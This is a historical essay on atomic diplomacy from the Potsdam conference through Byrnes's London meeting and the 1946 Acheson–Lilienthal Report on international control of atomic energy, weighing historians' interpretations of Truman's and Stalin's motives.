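The CIA had less excuse for its wrong forecast than the forecasters of 1945, because the Soviet programme was by then well under way. But it had almost no information from inside the project, whose workers knew little beyond their own tasks, and it did not yet know what Fuchs had given away. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test over the North Pacific. On 20 September a CIA office still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. Three days later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded one.

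## Potsdam and London: telling Stalin, and using the bomb as leverage

In July 1945, Truman travelled to Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Stalin and Churchill. His advisers wanted him to tell Stalin about the bomb there. Truman also hoped the bomb would strengthen his negotiating position, and he had delayed the meeting until he could find out whether it worked.

### Waiting for the test

On 14 May Stimson told John McCloy, his assistant secretary, that the Soviets needed American industry and that a unique weapon was on its way, which together gave Washington a "royal straight flush". The next day he wrote in his diary that it would be terrible to gamble for such high stakes without the "master card" in hand. On 21 May Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he was delaying the talks until July so that the test would come first, and he told Stimson the same on 6 June.

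Truman told others that he needed the time for the federal budget. Bernstein doubts that this was the main reason, because Truman had no need to invent an atomic motive when talking to Davies, who favoured friendship with Moscow and had not asked for a delay. Burr says that Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, historians on opposite sides of the argument over who started the Cold War, both deny that Truman timed the conference to intimidate the Soviets. They could be right even if Bernstein is right about the delay, because if Truman expected the bomb to strengthen his position, he had reason to wait for it whether or not he meant to threaten anyone.

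Los Alamos first scheduled the test for 4 July, then moved it to 13 July and then to 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

On 6 June Truman and Stimson discussed what Moscow should give in return for a share in atomic energy. Both were thinking of settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria, although neither had worked out what kind of partnership they would offer. On 3 July Stimson passed on the Interim Committee's advice about what Truman should tell Stalin at Potsdam if the two leaders were on good terms. He added that Truman should say he knew the Soviets were working on a bomb too.

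### The reports from New Mexico

News of the test reached Truman in stages. On 17 July Stimson's assistant George Harrison cabled from Washington that it had succeeded, and likened its light to one visible from Washington at Stimson's estate on Long Island, 250 miles away. Stalin had meanwhile promised to enter the war against Japan by 15 August, and Truman wrote in his diary on the 17th, "Fini Japs when that comes about." On 18 July he ate alone with Churchill and discussed the test. In his diary entry, as quoted by Awesome Stories, he wrote that he had decided to tell Stalin at "an opportune time". He now believed that Japan would surrender before the Soviets entered the war.

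Groves's full description of the explosion reached Truman on 21 July. Stimson found him "tremendously pepped up" by it, and Truman said it gave him an entirely new feeling of confidence. On 17 July Churchill had been reluctant to tell the Soviets about the bomb, but by 23 July he no longer minded their knowing and wanted to use it as an argument in the negotiations.

### Stimson's paper on sharing

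Stimson left Truman another paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, on 21 July. He had dictated it two days earlier, after a long talk with his aide Harvey Bundy and McCloy about why relations with the Soviets kept going wrong. Stimson argued that a free country and a police state could never trust each other for long, and that a successor might drop any policy Stalin had agreed to. He concluded that no world organization could control atomic energy effectively while a secret police ruled one of its leading members.

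Stimson thought the United States could press Stalin to put into effect the Soviet constitution of 1936, which promised free speech, assembly and press. It could also attach conditions to any territory, loans or bases Stalin asked for. If safe sharing required reform, Stimson wrote, "we must go slowly" in disclosing anything or letting the Soviets take part. Meanwhile, the government should keep considering how to use its head start, and the Soviet wish to share in it, to help bring about reform.

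This was very different from Stimson's advice of 3 July. Stalin would have had to give up the secret police on which his power rested, a far greater concession than admitting inspectors to mines and laboratories. The constitution was poor evidence that he might agree, since he had adopted it just before the worst of his purges. Averell Harriman, who had dealt with Moscow since 1941, read the paper on 20 July. He thought its diagnosis exactly correct but saw little chance of changing the Soviet system, and his pessimism troubled Stimson greatly.

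Stimson told Truman that the paper was not official and did not even contain his matured opinions. Truman gave it back on 22 July and said he agreed with it. His agreement may mean very little, because, as Bernstein points out, Truman sometimes agreed politely with the elderly Stimson and then did something else. Stimson dropped the condition in a memorandum to Truman that September.

### The conversation of 24 July

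The leaders began their formal session at five in the afternoon on 24 July, and the State Department lists Truman's conversation with Stalin at half past seven. As the meeting broke up, Truman walked round the table to Stalin. The State Department's editors found no official record of what Truman said, so the evidence is mainly memoirs by men who were mostly watching from a distance, including Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, and Charles Bohlen, his interpreter.

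| Witness | How he knew | What Truman said | How Stalin responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | Spoke to Stalin | "A new weapon of unusual destructive force" | Glad to hear it; hoped for "good use of it against the Japanese" |
| Byrnes | Truman told him afterwards | A new bomb far more destructive than any other, for use very soon unless Japan surrendered | Glad to hear of it; hoped the Americans would use it |
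| Leahy | At the session; Truman told him of the reply | A weapon more powerful than any yet seen in war | No special interest |
| Churchill | Watched from about five yards away | Did not hear | Seemed delighted; asked no question, according to Truman |
| Bohlen | Watched from across the room | Did not hear | Offhand |
| Molotov | Claimed to have been there | A special and extraordinary weapon, without the word "atomic" | Very calm |

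The witnesses do not agree on who interpreted. Churchill described seeing the two leaders with "only their interpreters". The Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* says Truman approached Stalin without one, as does Gosling. Truman spoke no Russian and Stalin no English, so someone must have interpreted. The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* quotes Bohlen's explanation that the Soviet interpreter, Pavlov, translated, and that Truman and Byrnes were wrong to remember Bohlen as present. This is probably right, because Bohlen had no obvious reason to deny being there. If so, Truman went over without his own interpreter, and no American could have checked how his words were translated.

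Molotov's account has a similar problem. The historian Michael Gordin notes that nobody else saw Molotov take part in the conversation, although Stalin almost certainly told him about it immediately afterwards.

It is harder to establish whether Truman used the word "bomb" or warned that he would soon use the weapon on Japan. Only Byrnes reported either. He published his account in 1947, eight years before Truman's memoir, but he was repeating what Truman had told him. None of these witnesses reported that Truman called the weapon atomic or mentioned the test in New Mexico. The State Department's *The Potsdam Conference, 1945* therefore goes beyond this evidence in stating that Truman informed Stalin of the successful detonation. Truman also left out the hope of future talks on control, which the Interim Committee and Stimson had both suggested including.

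Bernstein offers three explanations for why Truman said so little, and thinks all of them may be true. Truman may have wanted to delay Soviet entry into the Pacific war. Byrnes later said he had feared Stalin would declare war on Japan at once if he understood what the weapon was, though Truman denied receiving such advice. Truman may also have thought using the bomb would impress Stalin more if it came as a surprise. Finally, he had no policy on sharing atomic energy and did not want Stalin to ask about it.

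The simplest explanation is that Truman had no policy, the difficulty Byrnes had raised in May. The Nuclear Museum suggests instead that Truman was inclined to tell Stalin to strengthen his bargaining position. But he hid the one fact that would have strengthened it, which fits badly with that motive.

### What Stalin understood

Truman believed that Stalin had not understood the hint. He said so in a note on the back of a photograph of the conference, which the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* reproduces. Leahy got the same impression from Truman. Byrnes also thought that Stalin had not understood, but told his friend Walter Brown that Stalin would grasp the hint's importance by the next day.

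Stalin left no account of his own. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander in Germany, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin told Molotov about the conversation that evening and said they would have to get Kurchatov to speed things up. Zhukov wrote this more than twenty years later, but it fits what Stalin knew at the time. After nearly four years of reports from his spies, Stalin almost certainly understood what kind of weapon Truman meant.

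Stalin may not have known that the test had succeeded, or grasped how much it mattered. He began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, which suggests that neither the spies' reports nor Truman's remark had fully persuaded him.

Stalin had good reasons to look uninterested. Asking about the weapon might have revealed what he knew, and visible concern would have shown Truman that it worked as a threat. He dropped the pretence on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, when he talked to Harriman about how difficult an atomic programme was and disclosed that Soviet scientists were working on one. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian of the end of the Pacific war, finds the conversation startling and takes it as a sign that Stalin took the bomb seriously.

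Soon after Stalin's reply, Truman (1945) wrote in *Personal diary, July 25, 1945* that it was good for the world that "Hitler's crowd or Stalin's" had not discovered the bomb.

### The war against Japan

American policy at Potsdam changed most clearly on Soviet help against Japan. At Yalta in February, Stalin had promised to enter the Pacific war two or three months after Germany's defeat, in return for concessions in China. Before entering, he wanted a treaty with the Chinese government confirming those concessions. At the time of Yalta, American planners were counting on the Red Army to pin down the large Japanese force in Manchuria. By April they no longer thought Soviet entry essential, because Japan had lost control of the sea and could not bring that force home.

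Truman still wanted Soviet help, and on 18 June he told his military chiefs that getting as much of it as he could would be one of his aims at Potsdam. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, replied that the Soviets were not indispensable and that there was no need to beg them.

After the test, Truman had Stimson ask Marshall whether he still thought Soviet help was needed. Marshall's answer was less clear than some historians have made it. Bernstein quotes Stimson's diary entry for 23 July, in which Stimson wrote that Marshall felt the new weapon made Soviet help unnecessary for defeating Japan. Burr takes the same entry to mean that Marshall was unsure and that Stimson was the one who thought the help unnecessary. In *1945 07 24 Stimson diary*, Stimson (1945) recorded telling Truman the next morning of "the implication that could be inferred" from Marshall's remarks. Marshall had also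 warned that even if Japan surrendered first, the Soviets could march into Manchuria and take what they wanted. Later on 24 July, Truman and Churchill approved a military plan that still called for encouraging Soviet entry.

Byrnes was much more definite. Brown noted on 20 July that Byrnes hoped the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, would stand firm in his talks with Moscow. Byrnes thought Stalin would then stay out of the war, Japan would surrender, and China would be safe. By 24 July he hoped only that an early surrender after an atomic bombing would limit what the Soviets could claim. Four days later he told James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, that he was most anxious to finish with Japan before the Soviets got in, and that he was particularly worried about the ports of Dairen and Port Arthur.

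Byrnes held up the Chinese talks for this purpose. Bernstein thinks Truman supported him for a more modest reason: Truman no longer needed Soviet help quickly, so he saw no point in pushing the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, into concessions that might weaken Chiang's government.

In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and nobody asked Stalin to sign. Bernstein attributes his exclusion to Truman's wish to avoid asking the Soviets for favours. The Department of Energy's account nevertheless names Stalin among those who issued the declaration.

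The bomb therefore gave Truman a reason to stop seeking Stalin's help against Japan, but he could not use it to keep Stalin out of the war. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, a week before the date Stalin had promised and without waiting for the treaty with China.

### Europe

On 22 July Churchill told Stimson that Truman had "stood up to the Russians in a most emphatic and decisive manner" the day before, and attributed this to the news of the test. Bernstein thinks the bomb probably also explains why Truman pushed harder for the Soviets to open up eastern Europe. But he finds it less clear that the substance of Truman's policy changed along with his manner.

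Bernstein's best candidate for a policy that the bomb changed is German reparations. Roosevelt had gone along with heavy Soviet demands at Yalta. At Potsdam, Truman and Byrnes insisted that each occupying country take reparations from its own zone, which made it easier to divide Germany. Bernstein suggests that Byrnes could accept this because the bomb had replaced a united Germany as a counterweight to Soviet power. The State Department's explanation is more ordinary: Truman and Byrnes wanted to avoid repeating the damage that reparations had done after the First World War. That motive is enough to explain their position, so reparations are weak evidence that the bomb changed American policy.

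Stalin still greatly impressed Truman well into the conference, according to the historian Robert Ferrell, whose view American Heritage reports. Truman's journal does not suggest that he was preparing for a showdown. Stalin held firm. The State Department credits his intelligence network, but the Red Army was also in the countries under discussion, and he would probably have held firm even if he had never heard of the bomb.

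### Was Hiroshima also meant for Moscow?

On 25 July the Army ordered its bomber crews to attack the first of four Japanese cities as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that concern about the Soviet Union shaped this decision more than the war with Japan did. He later went further, arguing that American leaders knew Japan would probably surrender if the Soviet Union entered the war and they promised to keep the emperor. He believed they chose the bomb anyway because it would give them power over Stalin in Europe and Asia.

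Bernstein accepts much of Alperovitz's evidence but ranks the motives the other way round. He argues that American leaders used the bomb mainly to end the war quickly and save American lives, and saw its effect on Moscow as a bonus. The bonus gave them one more reason not to look for alternatives, but he believes they would have used the bombs in the same way "even if Russia had not existed".

Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), describes a race in which Truman hoped to force Japan's surrender before the Soviets entered the war, while Stalin hurried to attack Japan before it surrendered. Maddox and Wilson Miscamble reject the Soviet motive. Miscamble argues in *The Most Controversial Decision* (2011) that Truman wanted to defeat Japan with the fewest American deaths and was not trying to intimidate Stalin.

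Some of this disagreement is about how far to trust witnesses. On 28 May 1945 Leo Szilard visited Byrnes to argue against using the bomb. Szilard wrote in 1949 that Byrnes had not claimed the bomb was necessary to win the war, but had thought that "possessing and demonstrating" it would make the Soviets more manageable in Europe. When Szilard repeated the story in 1960, he mentioned only possession. The change matters because the United States could have possessed the bomb without using it. Byrnes apparently denied Szilard's version altogether.

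Oppenheimer and Bundy provide better evidence that officials considered the postwar world, but it does not quite support Alperovitz's argument. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that his scientific panel had weighed the bomb's effect on postwar stability as well as on American lives. Bundy wrote in 1946 that some people had thought the world would never accept international control unless it saw the bomb used. That was a reason to impress everyone, including the American public, in order to reach an agreement.

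The historians also disagree about whether Truman believed he had another way to end the war. Alperovitz can point to "Fini Japs" and to Marshall's advice on 18 June that Soviet entry might finally tip Japan into surrender, though Marshall added that this might happen only after an American landing. The historian J. Samuel Walker cites an Army planner who, two weeks earlier, had called the end of the war "unpredictable", and concludes that officials were far from certain a Soviet attack would be enough. Maddox relies on an intelligence officer's memorandum of 13 July suggesting that Japan's approaches to Moscow might be an attempt to stave off defeat. Hasegawa thinks the same memorandum was only partly right.

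A draft of the Potsdam Declaration included a promise to keep the emperor, which was deleted before the declaration was issued. Hasegawa thinks that Truman knew Japan would refuse to surrender without the promise, and that he needed the refusal to justify the bomb. Bernstein attributes the deletion to objections from Cordell Hull and the military chiefs that had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. Hull warned Byrnes that the promise might stiffen Japanese resistance and cause trouble at home if it failed. The military chiefs feared it would make it harder to use the emperor's authority to get Japanese armies abroad to surrender.

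Concern about the Soviet Union directly affected one atomic decision, the choice of targets. Stimson removed Kyoto, the old imperial capital, from the list. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying it might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviets after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically.

The argument is hard to settle because both motives led to the same decision. A president who wanted to save American soldiers would use the bomb as soon as it was ready, and so would one who wanted to finish the war before Stalin joined it. The two motives could have been distinguished only if Truman had waited a few weeks for the Soviet attack, which he had time to do because the invasion of Japan was not due until November. He did not wait, which is the strongest point for Alperovitz and Hasegawa. But American soldiers and sailors were still dying, and few of Truman's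 advisers expected one or two bombs to end the war so quickly.

Bernstein's ranking fits the evidence best. Groves had told Stimson in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and nobody with influence over Truman argued for sparing Japan. Byrnes was close to Truman, and the papers on him are good evidence that he wanted to shut the Soviets out of the Far East. That aim explains part of the hurry, but Truman already intended to use the bomb and did not need Byrnes's reasons.

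### Byrnes in London

On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman told Americans in a radio address that the Balkan countries were not to be the sphere of influence of any one power. He also said that the United States would keep the secret of the bomb while the world remained lawless. Truman did not connect the two statements, but Bernstein considers them together the first, muted piece of atomic diplomacy.

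Byrnes intended to go further at the first meeting of the Council of Foreign Ministers, which the Potsdam conference had set up to draft the peace treaties. Stimson spoke to him shortly before he left for London and recorded that Byrnes looked to having "the presence of the bomb in his pocket, so to speak". McCloy had the same impression after a long talk with him. Both men disagreed with Byrnes, who therefore had no reason to exaggerate his toughness to them. He seems to have had no plan for using the bomb as leverage beyond relying on its existence.

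The meeting opened on 11 September. Two days later Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling, Byrnes would pull out an atomic bomb and let him have it. Molotov and the interpreter laughed. A few nights later, Molotov remarked that Byrnes had two advantages he could not match, eloquence and the atomic bomb. He also staged a scene in which he let slip that the Soviet Union had the bomb too and a colleague hurried him out of the room.

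Byrnes refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until the Soviets accepted broader governments there. Molotov would not agree. He asked for a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, in Italy's former colony of Libya, and for a share in controlling Japan, but the Americans and British gave him neither. After 22 September the ministers mostly argued over whether France and China could join discussions of treaties with Germany's former allies. The meeting ended in early October without even a communiqué.

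### Stalin's instructions

*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) contains cables Stalin sent Molotov in London, often several a day. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. The next day he wrote that they should not fear a meeting that ended without decisions, because the Soviet Union could then sign its own treaties with the countries it occupied.

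Molotov was more willing to bargain than Stalin. When Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for twenty to twenty-five years, Molotov thought the Soviet Union should support it if the Americans gave some ground on the Balkans. Stalin saw four hidden aims in the offer, among them an equal American role in Europe, and told Molotov to demand a pact against Japan first. On 27 September Stalin warned that the Allies were trying to break Molotov's will and ordered "absolute adamancy", even if the Americans made concessions. He added that any failure of the conference would be Byrnes's.

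Pechatnov attributes this toughness partly to the bomb. He believes Stalin thought being extra pushy was the best way to devalue the new American advantage. The strategy makes sense, because if Stalin had given way in London, Byrnes would have learned that the bomb gave him leverage and would have used it again at the next meeting. But this explanation is Pechatnov's inference. The cables he quotes from London are about Romania, Italy, Japan and procedure, and Stalin cared enough about eastern Europe to refuse concessions there regardless of the bomb.

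The cables also limit what we can conclude about atomic diplomacy from the failure in London. On 28 September Molotov was still prepared to make a deal if the Americans yielded on either the Balkans or Japan. Byrnes had no such offer to make and never openly threatened to use the bomb. London therefore showed only that an unspoken threat did not move Stalin without an acceptable offer.

In public, Soviet officials never admitted to being worried. They played down the bomb's military value, while newspapers and radio indirectly accused the United States of using it to pursue power. Stalin cancelled a visit by Zhukov to the United States to show his displeasure, but he remained open to talks and let Molotov describe the London meeting as no worse than earlier difficulties within the alliance.

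### How many bombs there were

The American arsenal was also much smaller than Byrnes's jokes implied. In July 1945 American planners expected to have three bombs in August, three more in September and perhaps seven or more in December. Production fell far short of this after Japan surrendered. According to declassified US government figures, the stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

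Only a small circle in Washington knew these numbers at the time. Stalin was better placed than most to estimate them, because Fuchs passed on the American production rates in September 1945. It is uncertain whether any estimate reached him before the London meeting ended. Even without one, he could see that the Americans were bringing their soldiers home and were unlikely to bomb a recent ally over the government of Romania.

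The bomb still affected Soviet behaviour, though not in the way Byrnes had hoped. In November Harriman reported from Moscow that the bomb had suddenly offset the power of the Red Army and must have revived an old Soviet feeling of insecurity. He thought this partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness in London. He had noticed that Communist election posters in Bulgaria in early September carried the words "we are not afraid of the atomic bomb". The British ambassador, Archibald Clark Kerr, also traced the growing Soviet bitterness to the moment when the bomb seemed to become an instrument of American policy.

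On 19 October Oppenheimer complained to Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, that Byrnes wanted to use the bomb as a pistol to get his way in diplomacy. Oppenheimer did not think this would work and expected the Soviets to rush to build their own bomb, which Stalin had ordered by decree two months earlier.

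## From Stimson's memorandum to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

On 11 September 1945, Stimson handed Truman a memorandum recommending that the United States offer the Soviets a part in controlling the bomb. Byrnes, who opened talks with Molotov in London the same day, was instead counting on the bomb to make the Soviets more manageable.

### Stimson's offer

At Potsdam, Stimson had thought that the Soviet Union should become a freer country before the United States shared anything. He dropped that condition in the covering letter to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). He still hoped for reform, but he had concluded that Moscow would resent a demand for it and that the United States could not use the bomb to bring it about.

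Stimson expected the Soviet Union to have its own bomb in four to twenty years. He cared less about the exact date than about whether the Soviets would by then be willing partners. He warned that if American diplomats kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. He noted signs that the race might already have started, and Stalin had in fact signed the decree for a crash programme three weeks earlier.

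Stimson's terms were generous. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock away the bombs it had if all three countries agreed never to use one without the consent of the other two. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. The Quebec Agreement already gave Britain a say over American use of the bomb, and Stimson's proposal would have given the Soviet Union a say as well.

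The memorandum contains nothing about inspection. The Soviet Union had no bombs and its laboratories were secret, so the United States would have openly locked away its own bombs in exchange for a promise nobody could check. Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, and wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

Above all, Stimson insisted that the proposal should come directly from the United States, with British backing. He thought the Soviets would not take it seriously if it came from a conference of many small countries. France and China could join once the three powers had agreed, and the United Nations could be brought in last.

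### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Truman put the idea to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Byrnes was still in London, so Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, attended in his place. Acheson supported Stimson, as did Henry Wallace and Robert Patterson, who was about to become Secretary of War. The opponents included James Forrestal, Fred Vinson of the Treasury and the attorney general, Tom Clark.

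Truman asked for written views, and Patterson argued for an approach to the Soviet Union in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. The people who had made the bomb had no doubt that the Soviets could make one without help, and even their most hopeful estimate was that the American monopoly would last twenty years. Scientists on the project also thought that a war fought with improved atomic weapons might end civilization. Patterson concluded that the United States should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead.

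The opponents worried more about Soviet conduct than about how long the monopoly would last. Forrestal argued that the bomb and the knowledge behind it belonged to the American people, and that trying to buy Soviet goodwill would repeat the mistake of appeasing Hitler. The comparison was crude, but Stimson's plan was easier to reject because it offered no way to tell whether Moscow was complying.

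Part of the quarrel was about telling the Soviets how to build a bomb, which Stimson had not suggested. Patterson pointed this out, probably because some people had misunderstood the plan. The misunderstanding lasted for years. Wu cites a State Department finding that fewer Americans approved of international control when pollsters mentioned "bomb secrets" in the same question.

### From Washington to Moscow to the United Nations

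Truman accepted the goal of international control but did not approach Moscow first. On 3 October he told Congress that he would begin with Britain and Canada. On 15 November he issued a declaration in Washington with Mackenzie King and Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July. They offered to share basic science with every country but would withhold knowledge of atomic energy's industrial uses until there were safeguards, because making bombs required much the same knowledge. They proposed that a United Nations commission work out the safeguards.

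The three leaders said they sought control because atomic weapons were more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. Many Americans still doubted the last point.

In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow, and Stalin agreed to the commission. The Soviets obtained one important addition, that on matters of security the commission would take its directions from the Security Council and answer to it. The ministers published their text on 27 December, and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. According to Wu, it gave the UNAEC four tasks:

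- to extend the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful purposes;
- to control atomic energy as far as necessary to keep it peaceful;
- to eliminate atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from national armaments;
- to protect countries that complied, through inspection and other safeguards, against those that did not.

Stalin gave up very little by agreeing quickly to the resolution. It did not commit him to admit any inspectors, and he could veto anything important in the Security Council. His agreement is therefore poor evidence against Stimson's warning about international conferences, or of how he would have answered a private American offer in September.

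The Moscow meeting also left Byrnes with the false impression that the Soviets did not know much about atomic energy, a view he expressed at a later meeting, according to a record Wu quotes. Conant had gone to Moscow with him and learned nothing about Soviet atomic work. At home, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of Congress pressed Truman to promise that he would release no atomic information until safeguards were in place, and he agreed.

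### Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants

On 7 January Byrnes appointed a committee to study the safeguards the United States would need. Acheson chaired it, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy as members. At their first meeting they concluded that the UNAEC would expect the American delegate to bring a plan, and that they needed people who could work on one nearly full time.

Acheson's committee chose five consultants. David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, and Harry Winne and Charles Thomas were senior executives at General Electric and Monsanto. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him the primary author of the report, though the central institution it proposed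 also looks a good deal like the Tennessee Valley Authority.

The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and met almost continuously from 25 February. At first they expected only to list the options, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, but they agreed on a single plan. They presented it on 16 March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

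Conant and Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, thought the first draft played down inspection too much. Lilienthal changed the wording, although Wu finds that the tone remained negative. McCloy asked whether the plan might open up Soviet society, much as Stimson had hoped to do in July. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an atomic agreement could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union.

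### Why inspection could not work on its own

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to make sure that each country used its mines and reactors for peaceful purposes.

The consultants' first difficulty was that a uranium mine, an enrichment plant or a reactor works in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product. Inspectors would also have to watch every step from the ore to the finished weapon, because the consultants thought no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

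Inspection would take many people. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for one gaseous diffusion plant, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Others would need to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. All of them would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, since an inspector who had never heard of a new process would not recognize a factory that used it.

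The consultants doubted that good engineers would join a purely policing agency, and thought it would attract the sort of men who had once joined the Prohibition squads. Foreigners asking questions in factories would cause friction everywhere, including in the United States. Sooner or later an official would threaten or bribe an inspector, or another government would accuse him of it. Each incident would increase suspicion, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

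A rough calculation, which is not the consultants' own, illustrates the measurement problem. The first Hanford reactors were designed to run at 250 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, or 250 grams a day at design power. It would therefore make the six kilograms in a Trinity-type bomb in 24 days. If its operators secretly held back 5 per cent, they would collect 12.5 grams a day and have enough for a bomb in 480 days, or about sixteen months. The real yield is usually a little below one gram. At 0.8 grams, the times would be 30 days and about twenty months.

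To catch this by bookkeeping, inspectors would have to know the reactor's output to within a few per cent. That is hard because the plutonium stays inside intensely radioactive fuel, and until chemists dissolve the fuel, everyone has to calculate the amount rather than measure it. A country with several reactors could take even less from each.

The consultants' main objection was political. They called inspection a vital part of any system and wanted to make the job small enough to be practical. Taken as a general rule, their pessimism about national plants was too sweeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has inspected nationally owned plants for decades, with instruments that did not exist in 1946. But the nuclear powers have never relied on it to keep one another disarmed, which was the consultants' aim.

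### "Dangerous" and "safe" activities

The consultants proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium. Any other uranium mine would then be illegal from the day it opened, and nobody would have to prove what the owner wanted the ore for. They called such a mine a "red light".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. The problems were obtaining the raw material, making enough fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. Other activities could stay in national or private hands.

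| Activity | Classification | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | Anyone |
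| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Countries or private bodies under licence |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Countries or private bodies under licence |

The consultants expected this division to change. New discoveries might make a safe activity dangerous, so the Authority would have to keep reviewing which activities were safe.

The scheme depended on controlling uranium, since nobody can make plutonium, or use thorium, without it. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, this emphasis came from Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. Even a country that knew how to build a bomb could not do so without uranium ore.

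The published Acheson–Lilienthal Report also stated that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could not be sustained on earth for the foreseeable future. Yet Bush and Conant had warned Stimson in 1944 that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952. The possibility of a hydrogen bomb weakened the plan less than it might seem, because such a bomb still needs fissile material for the fission bomb that sets it off.

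Ore was a bigger problem. The consultants knew that prospectors would find new deposits, but they expected rich ones only in a few kinds of terrain, which would limit the area the Authority had to watch. Uranium turned out to be much more common than they had thought. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s this had made control of the mines unworkable.

### What the Authority would own and run

The Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would run the mines and refineries, hold the stocks, and sell by-products such as radium. It would also build and operate all enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and in time take over those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone would study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new kind of weapon.

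The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that the Authority develop atomic energy as well as police it. It compared the field to the airlines, whose growth attracted able young people. Much of the inspection would then happen in the course of other work. Geologists looking for ore would notice an illegal mine, and engineers advising on a licensed reactor would see how its owners were using it. Governments would lease their reactor fuel from the Authority and submit their reactor designs for approval, which would give the Authority's staff a right to visit.

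The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court of Justice, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. They did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

The Authority would have been a very large business. It could generate electricity from the heat of its plutonium reactors, and the consultants calculated that dangerous reactors would have to produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe ones. The Authority would therefore generate about half of the world's atomic power, inside countries that had their own electricity companies and economic plans. The consultants asked who would get this power, which mines would open first and how owners would be compensated, but left the answers to later negotiation.

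### Spreading the plants

International ownership could not stop a government from sending soldiers into a plant on its own territory. The consultants accepted that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries under a plan written into the Authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war, and they could take over similar plants on their own soil.

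Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that, as long as the main plants were all in the United States, other countries had to trust in American good intentions or develop secret programmes of their own. The State Department published their assessment, which was a fair account of why Stalin wanted a bomb.

The warning a seizure gave would depend on what was in the plant. A country that seized a working reactor like the one in the example above could make enough plutonium for a bomb every 24 days, in addition to whatever was in store. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to keep stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

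After a seizure, the arrangement would have let several countries start an atomic arms race from roughly the same point, but it would not have prevented the race. It offered little to a country with no plants on its territory, which would have to depend on others to respond. The consultants did not say which countries would get plants.

### Denatured fuel

Large power reactors could count as safe only because of denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element to make it less suitable for bombs but still usable as reactor fuel. Ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes again. The added isotope would be uranium-238 for uranium-235, and for plutonium it would be plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that had made a gun-type plutonium bomb unworkable.

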